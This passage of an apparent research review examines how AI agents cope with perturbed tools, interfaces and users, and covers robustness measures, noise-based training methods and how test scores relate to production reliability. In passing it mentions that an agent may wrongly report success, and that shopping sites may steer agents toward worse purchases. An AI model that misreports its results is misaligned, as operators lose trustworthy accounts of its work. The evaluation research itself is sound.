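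One failure traced in detail involves the corporate acquisition described earlier. The edit deleted the buyer's trading multiple from the notes, but the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure that its notes mentioned, then calculated the purchase price ($2,097.0 million) instead of the value created ($5,871.6 million).

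These 30 runs don't show how often agents notice a bad input, because the audit left out runs in which the model noticed the problem and recovered, which count as successes. The audit also covers only 13 tasks and one model, chosen because it had the largest loss on APEX-Agents. Ten of the runs come from APEX-Agents, where the fall from 88.0 to 47.0 over 300 runs means roughly 120 or more scored below their clean counterparts.

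Chance probably explains some, but not all, of the other 20 failures, which came from Toolathlon. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved seven Toolathlon tasks on its clean run, which gives 84 altered versions of solved tasks. An agent that repeats its successes three times out of four would fail about 20 of those even without the edits. But chance should also have turned some failures into successes, and the model's total score implies that it solved almost none of the altered versions of the 18 tasks it had failed.

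### How far 25 runs can support a ranking

Each clean Toolathlon score comes from about 25 tasks, each run once, so a score of 32% has a standard error of about 9 points. Part of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, but scores would also vary if the same tasks were repeated. On SWE-bench Verified, scores vary between identical runs by about 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which corresponds to nearly 7 points on 25 tasks.

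A single clean run can change the relative loss a lot, even for a leading model, as in the earlier Qwen3.8-Max example. With one fewer clean success on Toolathlon, Claude Opus 5 would have appeared to improve slightly under perturbation. The altered scores are steadier because each averages about 300 runs.

Some differences are too large for this explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the index, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4.4% on APEX-Agents and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%. The gap may exist because DeepSeek-V4-Pro also chose which input to alter and how, and a model may find it easier to handle edits that it selected itself.

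Part of the apparent robustness of the two leaders, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, could also come from having more runs or a different form of scoring than the other models. GPT-5.6 Sol's 34.0 on Toolathlon cannot come from 25 pass-or-fail runs, which would give a multiple of four. On APEX-Agents, where the grader gives partial credit, eight of the ten clean scores are multiples of four, and the exceptions are these two models.

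The choice of tasks may also have made the losses look smaller. The study included only the 25 of Toolathlon's 79 tasks on which every run finished within the computing budget. Tasks where an edit sent agents into long loops were probably more likely to be excluded.

### Evidence that stronger models lose less

The clearest evidence that stronger models are less brittle comes from *CAVEAT* (2026), which separates the effects of model size, generation and reasoning effort. It tests how often shopping agents make the best purchase on sites whose incentives conflict with the buyer's. At low reasoning effort, the three sizes of GPT-5.6 did so in 0.0% (Luna), 11.7% (Terra) and 51.7% (Sol) of cases. Among earlier generations, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 stayed at or near zero, and GPT-5.5 reached 11.7%. More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 51.7% to 90.0%, while GPT-5.5 levelled off at about 50%.

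These differences are large, but the test is closer to an attack than to a harmless change, because the site pushes the agent towards a worse purchase. Resisting a sales tactic and finding a moved button may be different skills. The percentages are also success rates under steering, so a model could score higher just by being better at shopping. Each model's drop from its score without steering would be more informative. *CAVEAT* does report that even the better models handled the same decisions less well under steering than in a matched control.

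Stronger models may also handle phone interruptions better, but the evidence is less certain. *D-GARA*, by Chen and colleagues, concludes that larger models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 resist pop-ups better, perhaps because they plan better, but the developers of those two models have not published their sizes. Among the three models of known size, the result depends on the measure. UI-TARS, with 72 billion parameters, lost 22% of its uninterrupted score, while Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion, lost 33%. But of the tasks each model had solved without an interruption, UI-TARS still solved 48% with one and Qwen2.5-VL solved 53%. The two models also differ in training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of size.

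Recent commercial models in the Princeton study kept almost all of their success when tools failed, but scores so close to perfect can't separate strong models from weak ones. The harness cleared most faults before any model saw them, and Rabanser and colleagues note that their tests leave out disruptions such as changes to a tool's version or a document's layout. Scores on paraphrases did vary, and the most robust agent there had modest accuracy.

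### Evidence that strength does not help

Zhou and colleagues compared models of different sizes within several families. They conclude that growing from 8 to 32 billion parameters raises clean accuracy, but that perturbations still reduce accuracy by about as much, or more. LoopTool's drop after a tool error grew from 29.6 to 39.6 points and Qwen3's from 29.3 to 37.7, while MUA-RL's barely changed (22.9 to 21.8).

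Part of that pattern comes from measuring the loss in points, which makes models with low clean scores look less brittle. Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest drop after tool errors (17.4 points) and the lowest clean score (51.8%). It lost about a third of its clean score, as did Qwen3-14B. The next table applies the same correction to accuracy over all 22 kinds of change.

| Family | Parameters | Clean | With changes | Relative loss |
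|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 67.3% | 44.8% | 33% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 74.9% | 52.9% | 29% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 75.4% | 52.4% | 31% |
| MUA-RL | 8 billion | 67.8% | 47.9% | 29% |
| MUA-RL | 14 billion | 62.8% | 47.0% | 25% |
| MUA-RL | 32 billion | 68.3% | 52.7% | 23% |
| LoopTool | 8 billion | 71.4% | 47.6% | 33% |
| LoopTool | 32 billion | 77.9% | 50.8% | 35% |

Larger models did slightly better in two families but not in the third, and most of the differences are within the margin of error. Contrary to the claim that accuracy rises with size in every family, MUA-RL's clean score was lower at 14 billion parameters than at 8 billion. Training mattered more than size in at least one comparison. Two models built on the same 3-billion-parameter base had similar clean scores, but after tool errors the one trained only to imitate examples dropped 57.7 points, while the one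 trained with reinforcement learning dropped 31.5.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* found no benefit from moving from a 20-billion to a 120-billion-parameter model. The estimated difference in the share of the fault-free score kept was almost zero (−0.009), but the uncertainty interval runs from −0.39 to 0.37. Since the average model kept only about 40% of its score, that interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm. The two models also had nearly equal fault-free scores, so the experiment gives little evidence on whether models that score higher without faults are less brittle. Most of the faults disabled every tool permanently, which left both models little chance to recover.

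In runs with faults, the larger model finished 91.1% and the smaller model 95.6%, but about half of that gap also existed without faults. Almost all of the larger model's unfinished runs hit the time limit. Both models ran on the same consumer hardware, where a larger model is usually slower, so the gap may reflect speed more than poor recovery from faults.

Zheng and colleagues have the opposite problem from Princeton, because their seven models solved nearly every clean task and the clean scores varied too little to predict anything. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models on scientific tasks over many turns and altered the evidence, reasoning or conclusions along the way. It makes the stronger claim that agents with higher clean accuracy can lose more. Models often continued with the false information, as in the audit by Xu and colleagues. False reasoning is not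 a harmless change, but the result suggests that solving a problem and checking what one has been told are separate abilities.

### How the measure decides the answer

In the Toolathlon scores from Xu and colleagues, stronger models look less brittle when loss is measured as a share of the clean score, but much less so when it is measured in points. Models with higher clean scores lost a clearly smaller share (rank correlation about −0.77), while the rank correlation between clean score and points lost is only −0.15. The models lost between 3.7 and 9.0 points whatever their clean score, and a similar drop is a larger share of a low score.

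Other definitions are also biased. *OccuBench* (2026), which tests 15 models on 382 professional tasks, divides the worst score from three fault conditions by the clean score. That suits an operator concerned with worst-case performance, but the worst of three results will usually be a little below average even if faults have no effect. The capped ratio, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists among its standard formulas, has the downward bias described earlier.

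Noise can also create a false link between strength and brittleness. Suppose two models are equally good, but one gets lucky on its clean runs and not on its altered runs. That model will have both the higher clean score and the larger drop. A study that uses the same clean runs to rank models and to calculate their drops will therefore tend to make stronger models look more brittle. Xu and colleagues avoid this by ranking models on an outside index.

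The harness can also affect how brittle a model is. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) tested coding agents on code that had been rewritten without changing its behavior. On SWE-bench Verified, a Qwen model was the most robust in one harness, losing 0.2 points, and the most brittle in another, losing 5.5. With the same switch, a MiniMax model's loss fell from 2.7 points to 0.5. Comparisons on 28 tasks are noisy, and no combination of model and harness showed a significant loss on both of the study's benchmarks. Still, a ranking from a single harness, such as the one in *AgentPerturb*, may not hold in another.

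### What a decisive test would need

*Agentic Performance at the Edge* (2026) measures performance without perturbations, but its design is a useful starting point. It examines model size and generation separately and keeps the tasks, tools, scoring and settings the same for every model. A perturbation study could do the same by comparing several sizes of a model within one generation, then successive generations at about the same size, with reasoning effort fixed. The time limit should be long enough that models don't fail just for being slow.

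Testing whether clean scores predict robustness takes many more models. Researchers would need roughly 60 models to detect a rank correlation of 0.35, about the size Xu and colleagues found, with 80% power. They would also need one set of clean runs to rank the models and a separate set as the baseline.

They would also have to account for stronger models solving harder tasks. If a strong model's successes in the unaltered environment include long tasks that weaker models never finish, those tasks give it more chances to fail when the environment changes. A fair comparison would take tasks that both models solved reliably in earlier runs and run them again with and without the changes. The changes should be strong enough to keep scores below the maximum but still allow the agent to notice and recover. Running everything in at least two harnesses would show whether the ranking is due to the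 models or the software around them.

An operator choosing a model may care more about which agent works best after the change than about how much each agent's score drops. On Toolathlon, the ten models ranked almost the same on clean and altered tasks, so choosing by clean score would have worked well. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best clean score but came seventh once the tasks changed.

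## Training on varied environments, a method from robotics

A developer whose agent fails on unfamiliar pages or error messages can train it on many different ones. The method comes from robotics, where learning in simulation is much cheaper than learning on real hardware. Simulated friction and lighting never quite match the real ones, so a program that can hold an object in simulation may drop it when controlling a real hand. Researchers call this mismatch the sim-to-real gap.

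### Domain randomization

Domain randomization changes the simulator's settings throughout training. Let θ be the parameters that training adjusts, ξ the settings of one simulated environment, and J(θ, ξ) the average reward that a program with parameters θ earns in that environment. Training looks for

max over θ of E[J(θ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from a broad distribution

Because training aims for the highest average success, the mix of environments affects what the agent learns. Suppose the rebooking agent can learn one of two habits. The first succeeds on 90% of tasks on the airline's current site and 30% on redesigned ones, and the second succeeds on 80% of tasks everywhere. If half the training uses redesigned sites, the second habit has the higher average (80% against 60%), though its success rate on the current site is 10 points lower. The first habit has the higher average only if the current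 site makes up more than about 83% of training.

An agent can avoid this trade-off if it can recognise which site it is on and adapt. Robotics researchers often give the program a memory for this purpose. A language model has something similar because earlier steps remain in its input.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures to train a program to locate objects. The program located real objects to within 1.5 cm, even when other objects partly hid them, and was accurate enough to guide a robot's grasp in a cluttered scene.

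In 2018, OpenAI used the method to train a robot hand to manipulate objects. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually calibrate the simulator against the real system first, so that the random variations cover real conditions. The trained program can run on a real robot without further training.

A year later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice of range with an algorithm that makes the simulated environments more varied and harder as training proceeds. Programs with a memory also showed signs of adapting to their environment during the test.

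### From friction to error messages

The method has a rough equivalent for software agents.

| What varies in robot training | What could vary for the rebooking agent |
|---|---|
| Textures and lighting | The customer's wording and the page layout |
| Clutter around the object | Tools the agent doesn't need |
| Friction and motor response | Timeouts and error messages |

The analogy with robotics works best for changes that an agent should ignore. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) states that randomizing a factor teaches a model to disregard it if the right answer doesn't depend on it. For example, a cube's colour doesn't affect its position, just as paraphrasing a request shouldn't affect which flight an agent books. But a timeout does affect what the agent should do next, so the agent has to learn how to respond to it.

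Software changes also have no natural range. If the real friction lies between 0.6 and 0.9, engineers can train a robot on values from 0.4 to 1.1 and be confident of covering it. Tool names have no such range, so an agent trained on "change_booking" and "modify_booking" may not recognize the next name the airline gives the tool. A website redesign can also add a confirmation page, which changes the steps of the task as well as its appearance.

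### ToolRL-DR

Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to tool calls in *AgentRobustBench*. Their method, ToolRL-DR, works as follows:

1. It starts from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, and an existing reinforcement-learning recipe. The model answers each example several times, a program scores the format and correctness of each tool call, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average.
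2. It replaces the recipe's 4,000 clean examples with 3,984 altered ones, of which 3,905 are for training and 79 for choosing the final version. The alterations cover the benchmark's 16 kinds of typo, rewording, added tool and misleading tool information.
3. It leaves out runtime errors, such as timeouts, because a fixed example cannot show how a tool responds to the model's own call. This also makes it possible to test whether the training helps with changes it didn't include.

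*Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) distinguishes randomization, which changes the simulator, from data augmentation, which only edits the observations it produces. ToolRL-DR edits stored examples, so it is closer to augmentation.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. A fourth model trained on roughly equal numbers of clean and altered examples.

| Training | Clean requests | Misleading tool information | Error after the first call |
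|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 60.8 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| Clean examples | 63.8 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| Altered examples | 64.3 | 31.2 | 41.2 |
| Half clean, half altered | 65.8 | 29.5 | 42.6 |

Training on altered examples did not measurably reduce clean accuracy. Zhou and colleagues report that the model kept roughly three quarters of its clean accuracy under perturbation, which matches a calculation that excludes runtime errors (75%, against 68% for the model trained on clean examples). Across all 22 kinds of change, the figures are 72% and 63%.

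Training on altered examples helped less with some kinds of misleading information than with others. In two of the six kinds, the test adds a tool with an abbreviated name and makes it the only correct choice. For the question "What is the capital of Brazil?", the original tool country_info.capital is still on the list, but the answer key requires cou_info.cap. The edit therefore changes the right answer, whereas a model can learn to ignore a factor only if the right answer stays the same. On these 288 cases, the training raised the number of correct answers only from 19 to 37 (7% to 13%). On the other four kinds, it raised accuracy from 27% to 44%.

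### Did the model learn to retry?

After a runtime error, accuracy fell 31.5 points from its clean level for the model trained on clean examples and 23.1 points for the model trained on altered examples. Zhou and colleagues describe this as closing about 27% of the gap without any training on runtime errors. They suggest that training on altered examples makes the model more persistent, so it retries more often.

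The failure records support part of this explanation. The model trained on clean examples made no second tool call in 380 of 1,194 runs with an error, compared with 240 for the model trained on altered examples. In one of the 380 runs, a customer's balance lookup timed out, and the model asked for the access token again instead of repeating the call. Training on altered examples added 106 correct second calls and 34 wrong ones.

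But the starting model's results suggest a different explanation for the persistence. Its accuracy fell 23.7 points after an error, almost the same drop as for the model trained on altered examples. Clean training seems to have made the model worse at handling errors, and altered examples seem mostly to have prevented this. The model trained on altered examples was 4.1 points more accurate than the starting model after errors, but it was also 3.5 points more accurate on clean requests. There are no failure records for the starting model, so it isn't clear how often it retried.

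The results also vary by type of error. On timeouts, rate limits and authentication errors, the model trained on altered examples was within 2 points of the starting model. On server errors, malformed responses and changed data formats, it was 5 to 10 points better. So some improvement over the starting model is possible, but each of these differences is close to the margin of error.

The test also rewards retrying when it would usually be pointless. For example, a model gets full credit for repeating a call after an authentication error saying that its credentials are invalid or expired.

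Recurring errors would be a stronger test of persistence. When the timeout could occur up to three times instead of once, the success rate of the model trained on clean examples fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. Zhou and colleagues don't report this test for the model trained on altered examples.

### Learning to act under noise

An agent can learn how to respond to a failed tool if the failure happens during training. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained agents this way on whole tasks, using a method they call NoisyAgent:

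1. The agent attempts each training task many times, at first only in clean conditions. Later, up to half of the attempts include noise.
2. A separate language model adds messy user messages and faulty tool results, mostly of the same kinds as in *AgentNoiseBench*, without changing the user's goal.
3. The method compares each attempt's reward with the average of its own group, clean or noisy, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation.
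4. When the success rate under noise comes within 5 points of the clean rate, the method adds more noise and makes it more severe.

The third step gives more credit for success in difficult conditions. Suppose 80% of clean attempts and 40% of noisy ones succeed. With separate groups, a noisy success scores +1.22 and a clean success +0.50. If the method pooled equal numbers of clean and noisy attempts, every success would score +0.82.

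The fourth step resembles the automatic widening of the range in robotics, but its rule could increase the noise before the agent has learned the task, because an agent that fails nearly every clean task also has a small gap between its clean and noisy scores.

Chen and colleagues compared NoisyAgent with three reinforcement-learning methods trained only on clean tasks. GSPO is the fairest comparison because NoisyAgent is built on it, and the other two scored within little more than a point of it on average. These are average success rates over six sets of customer-service, delivery and travel tasks:

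| Model and training | Clean tasks | Noisy tasks | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 19.3% | 14.9% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSPO | 28.6% | 22.1% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, NoisyAgent | 29.9% | 25.9% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B, no further training | 28.7% | 21.5% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B, GSPO | 35.9% | 27.5% | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B, NoisyAgent | 37.7% | 32.1% | 15% |

Clean training raised both scores but hardly changed the share lost to noise. Adding noise during training cut that share by more than a third. NoisyAgent also beat GSPO on clean tasks in all twelve combinations of model and task set, by 0.5 to 3 points. These comparisons come from only two pairs of trained models, and the paper doesn't report repeated training runs, so the gains on clean tasks are less certain than the gains under noise.

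Two details make it harder to tell how far the results extend beyond training. The paper says in one place that training used newly generated environments, and in another that it used tasks from the same benchmarks as the clean tests. If the second statement is right, familiarity with the tasks may have raised every trained model's scores. The noisy tests come from *AgentNoiseBench*, which shares several authors with the new paper. Because training used similar noise, these tests measure how well the agent handles new examples of familiar problems.

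### The cost on clean tasks

A test with Qwen3-8B on delivery tasks shows that the amount of noise matters:

| Training | Clean tasks | Noisy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.75% | 11.75% |
| Clean attempts only | 21.25% | 16.00% |
| Noise in every attempt | 14.75% | 13.25% |
| Noise of fixed difficulty in some attempts | 21.50% | 20.00% |
| Full method | 22.25% | 21.50% |

Adding noise to every attempt removed nearly all the benefit of training, even on noisy tasks. Mixing clean and noisy attempts provided most of the gain. Gradually raising the difficulty added only 1.5 percentage points on noisy tasks, or six more successes in 400 runs, which could easily be chance.

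ToolRL-DR, by contrast, replaced every clean example with an altered one without losing accuracy on clean examples. Task length may explain the difference. A model that makes only one tool call can still often succeed on an altered example and learn from the reward. In a long task, repeated noise can make success so rare that the agent has little to learn from.

Training with noise also changed how the agents worked. On noisy retail tasks, the agent trained with NoisyAgent made 11.4 tool calls on average, compared with 13.7 for the GSPO agent. Training with ToolRL-DR, however, made a model call tools more often after an error. These results are compatible, because an agent can improve by retrying a call it would otherwise have abandoned or by skipping calls it doesn't need. Even on clean tasks, the NoisyAgent model generated about 24% more text than the GSPO agent, counting its reasoning,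 and an operator would pay for that extra text on every request.

### Transfer to changes outside the training

The best evidence of transfer comes from a smaller ToolRL-DR experiment. Zhou and colleagues trained one model on typos, rewording and added tools, and another on the same number of examples that also included misleading tool information. Accuracy on misleading information was 18.8% after clean training, 23.0% for the first model and 30.3% for the second. The 4.2-point gain from training on unrelated changes is statistically significant (95% interval 1.6 to 6.8), but including misleading information in training added another 7.3 points.

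Even training agents directly on a type of change doesn't always help them handle it. ToolRL-DR's training included examples with duplicate and similar tools, yet adding tools still lowered performance by 14.7 points, compared with 14.3 after clean training. Results on websites are also mixed. Training on several site versions helped agents on a version they hadn't seen, but light fine-tuning on altered screenshots did not improve grounding.

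A stronger test of NoisyAgent would train the agent without one kind of noise, such as timeouts, and then test it on that kind. Comparing the result with both the starting model and a model trained only on clean tasks would show whether the agent had learned something new or had only avoided the damage that clean training can do.

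## From test results to reliability in production

A success rate from a test applies only to the conditions of that test. An agent in use meets a mixture of conditions, so its reliability depends on how often each one occurs as well as on how well the agent copes with it. One way to define production reliability is as a weighted average:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here w is the share of real cases that fall under a condition, s is the agent's success rate under that condition, and the shares add up to 1.

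Suppose the rebooking agent succeeds in 85% of cases under normal conditions, 60% when a tool fails and 40% when an interface has changed. If these conditions make up 70%, 20% and 10% of cases, its production reliability is 0.7 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 75.5%. Other shares give other answers:

| Normal | Failing tools | Changed interface | Production reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 81.5% |
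| 70% | 20% | 10% | 75.5% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 66.0% |

The agent and its test results are the same in every row. Few organisations publish such shares, so an outsider who knows all three success rates still can't tell which row applies.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) uses the standard engineering definition of reliability, the probability of operating without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. The weighted average applies to a specified environment, but it gives the chance of success in only one case. An agent that succeeds in 75.5% of cases has about a 6% chance of completing ten independent cases without a failure.

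### Why tests can be too optimistic or too harsh

Tests can overestimate reliability because they leave out conditions that occur in production. Most perturbation tests make one kind of change at a time, but an airline that migrates its database may rename fields and slow down its servers in the same week. Suppose a quarter of the failing-tool cases in the example (5% of all cases) also involve a changed interface, and the agent succeeds in only 20% of those. Production reliability then falls from 75.5% to 73.5%.

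Tests also tend to start from a fresh, fixed setup, while a deployed agent has to keep working through maintenance. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines how restarting, replacing or shutting down an agent's container can break an agent that was running correctly. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept using old models because newer ones broke their workflows.

Other features of tests make them too harsh. Several studies use a fault rate of 20% per call, so a task with ten calls has two faults on average. If only 20% of such tasks had a fault in production, the rate per call would be about 2.2%, and nine in ten of the affected tasks would have just one fault. The test score would then be too low to use for the failing-tools condition. Fault mixes drawn from public issue threads, like the MCP profile described earlier, probably also contain too many lasting faults.

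A bare test harness may lack a production system's retries, fallbacks and handovers to humans, and may have a tighter time limit. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 66% of the deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time to wait out a rate limit.

These errors may not cancel out. In the example, a one-point error in the normal success rate changes production reliability by 0.7 points, compared with 0.1 points for the same error in the changed-interface rate. An operator should therefore check the normal success rate first.

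### The same agent with simulated and real customers

Even on ordinary cases, a simulated customer may be easier to serve than a real one. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with 451 people. They kept the same GPT-5.2 agent, 165 airline and retail tasks, and grader. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better when most general-purpose models played the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

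People gave the agent less information. About 29% of their messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and simulated customers tended to supply names and order numbers all at once. If the full 14.2-point gap applied to the normal cases in the rebooking example, production reliability would fall from 75.5% to about 65.6%. That is close to a worst case, because the gap is measured from 77.8%, the highest of many simulated results, which luck probably raised somewhat.

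The participants also rated whether the agent had succeeded. Of the conversations that the grader had failed, they rated 70.6% as successful, and of those it had passed, they rated 33% as unsuccessful or only partly successful. These figures imply that the participants and the grader disagreed about nearly half of the conversations, although their overall success rates were similar (roughly 68% for the participants and 64% for the grader). Either can be wrong, because a customer may not notice a wrong entry in the database and the grader may reject an acceptable alternative.

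An agent's success also depends on who its customers are. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. This difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were not significant. An operator whose customers differ from the test participants therefore needs to weight test results by user group as well as by fault.

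Seshadri and colleagues also report that tests with simulated customers understate the agent's success on the hardest tasks. On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of the US participants. Some of that difference is a selection effect, because an agent that fails a task five times out of five will often have a true success rate above zero on it.

These studies come close to comparing benchmark results with live ones, but the participants were recruits playing a role. Real customers would have cared more about the flight and might have given up sooner.

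A similar problem affects frozen copies of websites. *UniACE* (2026) ran the same search tasks with live access and with saved pages. Scores were higher on the saved pages in all four comparisons, by 34.5 and 37.7 points in two of them. The researchers built the saved collection from the tasks' official reference sources, which probably made the right page much easier to find. The gap therefore reflects both the instability of the live web and the smaller number of pages to search.

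### What operators report

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main analysis covers the 86 survey responses that described systems in production or pilot use. All the answers are self-reported, and many respondents came from the researchers' own networks and events. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

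Deployed agents worked under much tighter control than most agents in laboratory tests:

- 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.
- 16 of the 20 interviewed teams used workflows with steps fixed in advance.
- 74% relied on people to check results (of 31 who answered that question).
- 15 of the 20 teams had no benchmark, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between live versions.

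Without a benchmark, a team has no test score to compare with its production results. In the survey, practitioners most often ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority (38%). But the survey covers only agents that reached at least a pilot, so it can't show how many projects failed earlier because the agent was unreliable.

*AlphaEval* (2026) tests agents on 94 tasks built from companies' own requirements. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness, scored 64.41 out of 100, and the same model scored 53.45 in Codex. Average scores ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources, so an estimate of performance in production also needs to weight each kind of work by its share of the total. *AlphaEval* presents its top score as evidence of a gap between research and production, but measuring that gap would require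 a score on matched research tasks. The benchmark also has no live users.

Public failure reports come from real use, but they don't show how often agents fail because people don't report sessions that went well. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, compared 397 failures described in research papers with 1,196 from GitHub. The papers emphasised planning and reasoning, while the GitHub reports concentrated on execution, tools and infrastructure. Li and colleagues caution that this difference may reflect which failures each source makes visible. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures in 16,586 GitHub issues about coding tools and rated nearly 60% of those failures high or critical.

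Operators' incident reports have the same limit. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) draws on 22 published reports of silent failures in one production system. The author built that system and wrote the reports with help from Claude, so the evidence is detailed but entirely self-reported.

### Tolerant agents or predictable environments

An operator can make an agent tolerate unpredictable conditions, or ask the owners of websites and services to make their systems more predictable. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) argue for predictable environments. They use δ for the chance that an environment responds correctly to one step. If a task needs *k* independent steps and the agent cannot retry, its chance of success is at most δ^k. For six steps, that limit is 53% at δ = 0.9 and 26% at δ = 0.8.

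The strongest argument for redesign is that it can fix errors an agent cannot detect, such as the plausible wrong fares described earlier. If the airline corrects its fare feed or adds a way to verify it, every agent benefits at once. Ding and Wang ask for consistent answers to repeated queries, rankings based only on relevance, an independent way to check each item, and a guaranteed response time. They also want platforms to measure and publish δ as they now publish uptime.

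One advantage of tolerance is that the operator controls it. A travel agency's software, for example, has to work with hundreds of airlines, hotels and payment services, most of which won't rebuild their systems for it. Training can also help. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, practice under noise cut the share of success lost by more than a third.

Ding and Wang's own formula also implies that tolerance matters more than they claim. They argue that better environments bring exponential returns and more robust models at best linear ones. But if an agent recovers from half of the wrong responses at δ = 0.9, its success per step rises to 0.95 and its success over six steps rises from 53% to 74%, exactly as if δ itself had risen to 0.95.

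Retries change the result even more. Ding and Wang promise to retract their position if agents exceed 90% success on tasks of eight or more steps in today's typical business interfaces. They say their theory predicts less than 50% on such tasks at δ = 0.9, even with generous retries, but their retry formula gives 92% with two attempts per step. The 92% holds only if the agent notices each wrong response and the second attempt is independent of the first, so it does not apply to silent or lasting faults.

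*Grounded Scaling* is a position paper, and its values for δ are illustrative. Ding and Wang work at Alibaba, which runs the kind of online marketplaces they want platforms to build on. They propose a test on τ-bench that replaces tool results with plausible wrong ones at five rates, but they have not run it. They predict 100% success when no tool results are wrong, which assumes that the agent never makes a mistake of its own.

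They also acknowledge that stable rankings can keep new sellers from being seen, and that small platforms may be unable to afford the verification services. They suggest a separate interface for agents so that people can keep personalised pages.

Many operators already redesign the agent's environment in modest ways. Teams in Pan and colleagues' study gave agents read-only access, tested changes in a sandbox, or placed a simplified interface between the agent and the live system. These measures make the environment more predictable without requiring its owner to change anything. An airline with both an ordinary site and an agent interface could compare redesign with training under noise by randomly assigning cases to each interface and to either a standard agent or a noise-trained one.

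### What an operator would need to record

To link test scores with outcomes, an operator needs a record of every case, including the ones that customers or agents abandoned.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, harness, instructions and tools | A change in any of them can explain a change in results |
| Tool errors, retries, restarts and interface changes | They determine the weights |
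| The type of request and, where privacy rules allow, the user group | Success differs between them |
| The outcome, from a source other than the agent | The agent may wrongly report success |
| Any correction by a person | It separates the agent's reliability from the whole system's |
| Whether the agent, the environment or both caused a failure | It shows what to repair |

Records of staff corrections can greatly change how reliable an agent appears. If the agent is right in 75.5% of cases and staff catch and fix 80% of its errors, customers get the right result in about 95%. An operator who sees only the final results might remove the staff check without expecting the rate to fall to 75.5%. Princeton therefore recommends stricter reliability requirements for agents that work without human review.

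With these records, an operator can split the gap between predicted and actual reliability into two parts. Suppose the tests predicted 75.5%, but in the logs the three conditions made up 60%, 25% and 15% of cases, and the agent succeeded in 80%, 60% and 45% of them respectively. Actual reliability is then 69.75%. Applying the test success rates to the logged shares gives 72%. So 3.5 points of the gap come from a harder mix of cases, and the other 2.25 come from differences between the agent's success rates in tests and in production under the same conditions.

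Test results can be compared with production results only if both measure success in the same way. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends logging the same automatic checks in production as in the test harness and investigating when the results differ. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run networks and IT systems, describes a range of test settings that ends with a canary release, in which the agent handles a small share of live work. It lists the tasks, tools, budgets and traces to report at each stage.

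Repeat tests can use only part of a benchmark. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, used 574 past benchmark runs of a data-analysis agent at Meta that has tens of thousands of monthly users. By choosing questions adaptively, they could estimate the full benchmark score to within about one point on average from 200 questions, 38.5% of the total. The team instead deployed fixed sets of questions, balanced by difficulty, because they were simpler to operate. This is the company's own account, and it does not show whether scores on the smaller tests match users' results.

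Automatic monitors need recalibration for each system. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a monitor calibrated on one model and used on another scored 0.527 at separating failing runs from healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance, and raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. After recalibration on the new model, it scored 0.885.

Logs will still miss most silent faults, because a wrong fare looks like any other fare. To estimate how common these faults are, the operator would have to check a random sample of cases against an independent source. If 10 of 500 randomly chosen bookings had a wrong fare, the estimated rate would be about 2%, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 4%.
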